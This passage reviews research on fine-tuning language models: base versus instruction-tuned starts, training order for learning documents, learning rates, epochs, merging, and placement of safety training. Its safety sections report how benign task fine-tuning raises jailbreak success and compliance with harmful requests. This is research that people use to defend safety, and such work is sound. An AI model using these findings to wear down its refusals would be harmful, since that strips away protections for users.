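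Jindal and colleagues didn't test the models on the news itself, so their results don't show which model learned more from it. They also didn't fine-tune the models on a task afterwards. A developer who plans to do that may not care if the model loses its answer format, since the task data will teach a new one.

The researchers did test one case in which task training came first and instruction tuning was added last. DocChat is a version of the Llama 3 base model that other developers fine-tuned to answer questions about documents. Adding the weight difference between Llama 3's Instruct and base models raised DocChat's IFEval score from 20.89 to 32.90, and adding Llama 3.1's difference raised it to 39.74. The researchers didn't check whether DocChat could still answer questions about documents as well as before. The method also did little for small models. Adding Qwen 2's difference to the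 1.5B base version of Qwen 2.5 raised the average score only from 51.24 to 51.35, while Qwen 2.5's own Instruct model scored 53.65.

*Intern-S1* used a small model to compare four training routes that all ended with fine-tuning. The routes started from either a base or an instruction-tuned model, with or without continued pretraining. The two starting models gave similar results except in coding, where the instruction-tuned one did better. The paper speculates that post-training had taught that model new coding skills, while in other subjects it had mostly brought out what the base model could already do. Whether or not that is right, the damage that Jindal and colleagues measured seems to matter less when a full round of fine-tuning follows.

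The Intern-S1 team also worried that an instruction-tuned start would leave too little variety for reinforcement learning. On mathematics problems, they measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities as 0.19 for a fine-tuned base model and 0.15 for an instruction-tuned model after continued pretraining and fine-tuning. If these figures use natural logarithms, they are equivalent to choosing among about 1.21 and 1.16 equally likely tokens, respectively. The team considers this gap small enough to fix by adjusting the reinforcement learning settings, but they base this on experience rather than a test. Only the instruction-tuned model had gone through continued pretraining, so the gap may not come from the starting model.

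### Questions before documents

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, tested the opposite order. They collected Wikipedia articles about films from 2023 and had a language model write about five questions on each. They used 1,720 articles and their questions for practice. The other 256 articles were the new documents, which Llama 2 read in training without seeing any of the questions about them. The scores are the percentages of those questions that it then answered with exactly the right words:

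| Training | 7B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| New documents only | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| All documents → practice questions | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| Everything mixed | 39.4 | 57.1 |
| Practice questions with their documents → new documents | 45.4 | 62.7 |
| Practice questions → the same with their documents → new documents | 48.1 | – |

The standard order, documents and then questions, did much worse than the reverse. Forgetting the new documents during the question stage can't explain the weaker result. When Jiang and colleagues mixed those documents into the question stage, the 7B model scored 30.2, against 30.3 without them.

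The researchers think the model has to learn how people will ask for facts before it can store them usefully. For example, the article on *Oppenheimer* says "editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" without repeating the film's name. A model that has practised questions such as who edited a film may link her name to the film as it reads. Tests of the order within the practice stage support this. When the model saw each set of questions three times and then the matching article three times, it scored 38.2, compared with 27.2 when the articles came first. The order mattered much less when questions and articles alternated (45.9 with questions first, 43.2 with articles first).

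The benefit also depended on repetition. With one pass over the practice data instead of three, the score was 33.3, only 3 points above the standard order. This order can also cause forgetting. When the 7B model was trained on the questions alone and then on the matching documents, its accuracy on those questions fell from nearly perfect to 30%. The better versions therefore keep the questions in the training mixture alongside the documents.

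Practice on other subjects also helped. A 7B model that had practised on articles about other topics scored 36.9 on the films, compared with 23.6 for the standard order with the same practice data. An instruction-tuned model, which has already answered many questions, might therefore absorb documents better than its base model, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test a chat model. They measured what the model learned from the documents, while Jindal and colleagues measured how reading documents affected the model's earlier skills. The two results are therefore compatible, and a developer who cares about both effects needs to measure both.

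### What task fine-tuning does to other skills

#### Learning rate

Training settings that work equally well for the task can differ greatly in how much they damage the model's other skills. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on chemistry questions, tool use or bar exam questions. They then tested nine skills the model already had, including coding, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. When they trained on tool use, a lower learning rate and smaller batch reduced the task score by 1 point but kept the score on the earlier skills 9 points higher.

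They suggest choosing the settings with the highest value of

U = gain on the task − w × loss on earlier skills

with w = 1. In chemistry, the best settings by this rule gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4, while the best settings for the task alone gained 36.8 and lost 8.5. The second choice is better only if w is below 2.2/7.1 = 0.31, meaning that a point of earlier skill is worth less than a third of a point on the task. For a survey predictor that will never write code or hold a conversation, w could reasonably be close to 0.

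A lower learning rate doesn't always avoid the trade-off. On the bar exam, the best settings by the same rule gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while settings that kept the loss within 2 points gained only 7.3. Training the model on its own answers, guided by a copy of itself that can see the reference answer, did better there, gaining 26.7 points and losing 5.4. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, also found that lower learning rates protect general skills at little cost to the task, but that no method they tried removed the trade-off completely.

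Joshi and colleagues found most of the damage on tests where the model has to write an answer. Scores on multiple-choice tests stayed fairly stable, which suggests that the models kept much of their knowledge but became worse at producing usable answers.

A lower learning rate isn't always better. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes training the base version of Qwen3 14B for one epoch on long worked solutions. The IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at a learning rate of 0.00005, but to 40.5% at 0.00001. A second epoch at the lower rate barely changed it (41.6%), although the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 58.6% to 69.4%. Perhaps a model that has only partly learned to write long solutions is worse than one that has learned fully. Small batches aren't always better either. In *Unveiling the Secret Recipe* (2024), batches of 4,000 examples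 gave better results than batches of 128 on mathematics, reasoning and code, though the learning rate schedule changed as well.

#### Number of epochs

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples from each of four customers of their company, Baseten. Held-out loss was lowest after about two epochs. With up to eight epochs, the quality of the task answers held steady or rose, but in about half of the cases the model got worse at following other instructions. Qwen3 8B's IFEval accuracy fell from 0.78 before training to 0.73 after two epochs on customer support data and 0.34 after eight. O'Neill et al. call Qwen3 8B a base model, but its high starting score suggests that it was the post-trained version.

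LoRA gave no protection from this erosion. For the same number of examples processed, training on 10,000 different examples gave a lower loss than repeating 5,000 in all 12 comparisons. Part of the erosion may come from the learning rate rather than repetition. In a single eight-epoch run where the rate stayed constant, IFEval accuracy fell to 0.15, compared with 0.39 when the rate declined as usual. Training for fewer epochs is therefore only a partial remedy, and Joshi and colleagues found that at a high learning rate the erosion starts early in training.

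#### Training objective

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six training objectives on instruction-tuned models and measured how often prompts designed to get around a model's refusals succeeded. Up to about 50,000 tokens of training, the objective made little difference. They report that with more training, ordinary supervised fine-tuning made models more vulnerable than most of the alternatives did.

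Their averages support this only weakly. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained on GSM8K, the average attack success rate over all amounts of training was 8.5% with supervised fine-tuning and 11.5% with a penalty for drifting from the original model. On the other three datasets, all six objectives were within 2 points of each other. Only ORPO stood out, with 6.8% on GSM8K. ORPO adds a term that favours a good answer over a bad one, which in this experiment meant a safe answer over an unsafe one. Its advantage may come from that extra safety data. However, after 800,000 tokens ORPO reached 60.0% accuracy on GSM8K, while another method with nearly the same vulnerability reached 73.5%.

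### Fine-tuning and merging a reasoning model

Reasoning models have a particular weakness as starting points, because most task data contain answers without any reasoning. Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation*, fine-tuned four reasoning models on such data and then moved the weights part of the way back towards the original model. They kept the largest share of the update at which the model still reasoned before answering every calibration question. The table gives the results for programming in Rust, with the average score on three unrelated benchmarks after the slash:

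| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker 7B | 56.9 / 45.4 | 57.3 / 32.9 | 60.7 / 46.0 |
| Qwen R1 Distill 7B | 30.6 / 51.0 | 50.1 / 48.6 | 41.6 / 50.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 46.2 / 59.9 | 50.0 / 59.4 | 50.0 / 59.4 |
| Apriel 15B | 62.8 / 56.9 | 63.6 / 56.5 | 66.5 / 59.4 |

After fine-tuning, OpenThinker never reasoned before answering. Merging restored its reasoning and its other skills, and improved its programming. With the Qwen model, merging erased 8.5 of the 19.5 points gained on the task. Olmo 3 kept reasoning throughout, so there was nothing to restore, and its merged model is the same as the fine-tuned one.

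Stopping the training early was a poor substitute, because in most cases the models began to skip their reasoning within the first quarter of training, before they had learned much of the task. Forcing the fine-tuned models to write some reasoning didn't restore their other skills either, so the damage went beyond the missing text. The whole procedure cost less than $10 per model, while reinforcement learning cost between $11 and $99. But Feng and colleagues saw no clear gain in early experiments on mathematical proofs, where the quality of the reasoning matters more. They didn't try base models.

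### Where to put safety training

Fine-tuning on task data can weaken an instruction-tuned model's safety behaviour even if the data contain nothing harmful. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on seven ordinary tasks. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.0002 generally improved task accuracy but also made the models comply with harmful requests more often, so a developer who looked only at task accuracy would choose the less safe model.

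Safety training that comes before task fine-tuning can be made to last longer. In *LoX* (2025), models went through safety training and were then fine-tuned on GSM8K. Afterwards, the model trained on 22,500 safety examples complied with 33% of harmful test requests, and the one trained on 65,600 complied with 15%. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that safety training also survives better when its examples differ more from the later task data. A developer who starts from a downloaded model can't change how many safety examples it was trained on or what they contained. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes adding safety data even earlier, in the last part of pretraining, which lowered the score on four general benchmarks from 41.1% to 40.2%, measured after all later stages. Only whoever does the pretraining can use this method.

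A base model has no safety training, so a developer who starts from one has to add it before release, and adding it last may weaken the task skill. *Safety Tax* (2025) calls this loss the "safety tax" in reasoning models. In that paper, reasoning training raised a model's harmfulness score from 16.7 to 60.4. Safety training brought the score back down but lowered accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in the reasoning score from just before safety training to just after, and the same drop is easy to measure for any other task.

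Smaller updates seem to reduce how much ability a model loses in safety training. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that safety training with LoRA made reasoning models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, while their reasoning stayed close to the original level. In *SafeGene* (2026), adding a reusable safety adapter after task fine-tuning left average task accuracy almost unchanged (90.12% against 90.06%). The share of successful attacks fell from about 40%, but 28% still succeeded.

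These tests measure accuracy on tasks with a right answer. Safety training could distort a survey predictor's probabilities, for instance on questions about drugs or crime, without changing which answer it ranks as most likely. A developer should therefore compare the predicted distributions before and after safety training. If the product shows only the predicted share for each answer on a fixed list, much of the usual safety training may be unnecessary, since users never see text from the model.

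### Training in sequence or mixing the data

In the Hugging Face discussion *Why an instruct model may not be ideal for further fine-tuning?*, opened by LucienShui, someone replied that they would expect the best results from training a base model on the new data alone or mixed with instructions, rather than on instructions first and then the new data. They gave no evidence, and little work tests this directly.

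The film experiment comes closest. For the 7B model, mixing everything scored 9 points higher than documents followed by questions, but 6 points lower than practice with questions followed by new documents. Order can matter even among ordinary tasks. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets one after another. When question answering from passages came last, the random-selection baseline had an average task score of 45.9, and 7.8% of attacks succeeded. When it came second, the average score was 51.6, and 15.5% of attacks succeeded.

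A developer who mixes instructions with task data on a base model also has to find good instruction data. Jindal and colleagues report that Meta used 10 million human-annotated examples for Llama 3 Instruct. Companies rarely publish such data, and an open collection may produce a weaker assistant than the Instruct model the developer could have downloaded. It is probably more practical to start from the Instruct model and mix a small amount of instruction data into the task data to help the model retain its existing skills.

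The choice of reminders can matter more than their number. Zhang and colleagues found that randomly chosen safety examples sometimes helped, sometimes did nothing, and sometimes made things worse. They then selected examples for which the model's own answer was furthest from a refusal. When safety examples made up 1% of the data, attacks on Llama 3 8B Instruct succeeded 59% of the time with randomly chosen examples and 14% with the selected ones. The same approach might work for other skills. A developer could collect the instructions that the model starts to get wrong during fine-tuning and add them to the mixture.

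### A trial for a developer who has both versions

A small trial with both models will tell a developer more about their own task than any of these studies can. It needs the usual conditions of a fair comparison, such as a suitable prompt format for each model, and could run as follows:

1. List the skills the finished product needs besides the task. For a survey predictor there may be none. For an assistant, a few tests may be enough. Joshi and colleagues found that MMLU, a mathematics test and a test of refusals led to the same settings as their full set of nine skills.
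2. Set aside two task tests, one from the same source as the training data and one from a different source.
3. Draw training sets of two sizes, such as 1,000 and 4,000 examples.
4. Search for a learning rate separately for each model. Joshi and colleagues start in the middle of a list of rates with a small batch. If the needed skills drop by more than 2 points, they try a lower rate, and otherwise a higher one. At the end they try a larger batch once. This took four runs instead of 21, and found the best settings for two of their three tasks. If no other skills matter, the loss on held-out task data can guide the search instead.
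5. Repeat the best run for each model with two more random seeds.
6. Score every model on both task tests and on the needed skills. Use the loss or a distance between distributions if the task needs probabilities.
7. Repeat the task tests with several wordings of the prompt. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, found that fine-tuning on one wording made the smaller Qwen3 models 54–71% less sensitive to changes in wording, but had no reliable effect on the 8B model.
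8. Add the base model's task update to the Instruct model and score the result too. This takes no further training.

Each model needs six runs per training set (four for the search and two for the repeats), or 24 in all. With at most 4,000 examples per run, this usually takes little compute compared with training the final model on the wrong version.

| Result | Order it favours |
|---|---|
| The base start does better on the unfamiliar test, and the product needs only the task | base → task |
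| The Instruct start does as well or better and keeps the needed skills | Instruct → task |
| The Instruct start does better but loses needed skills at every useful learning rate | Instruct → task data mixed with instructions, or merging with the original |
| The base start does better, but the product must also be an assistant | base → task, then add the instruction-tuning difference and test the task again |
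| Both models lack facts that are in the developer's documents | base → questions with their documents → remaining documents → task |

If one model's lead shrinks as the data grows from 1,000 to 4,000 examples, it may disappear with the full dataset. A steady lead on the unfamiliar test is a better reason to choose that model, because more data of the same kind probably won't remove it.
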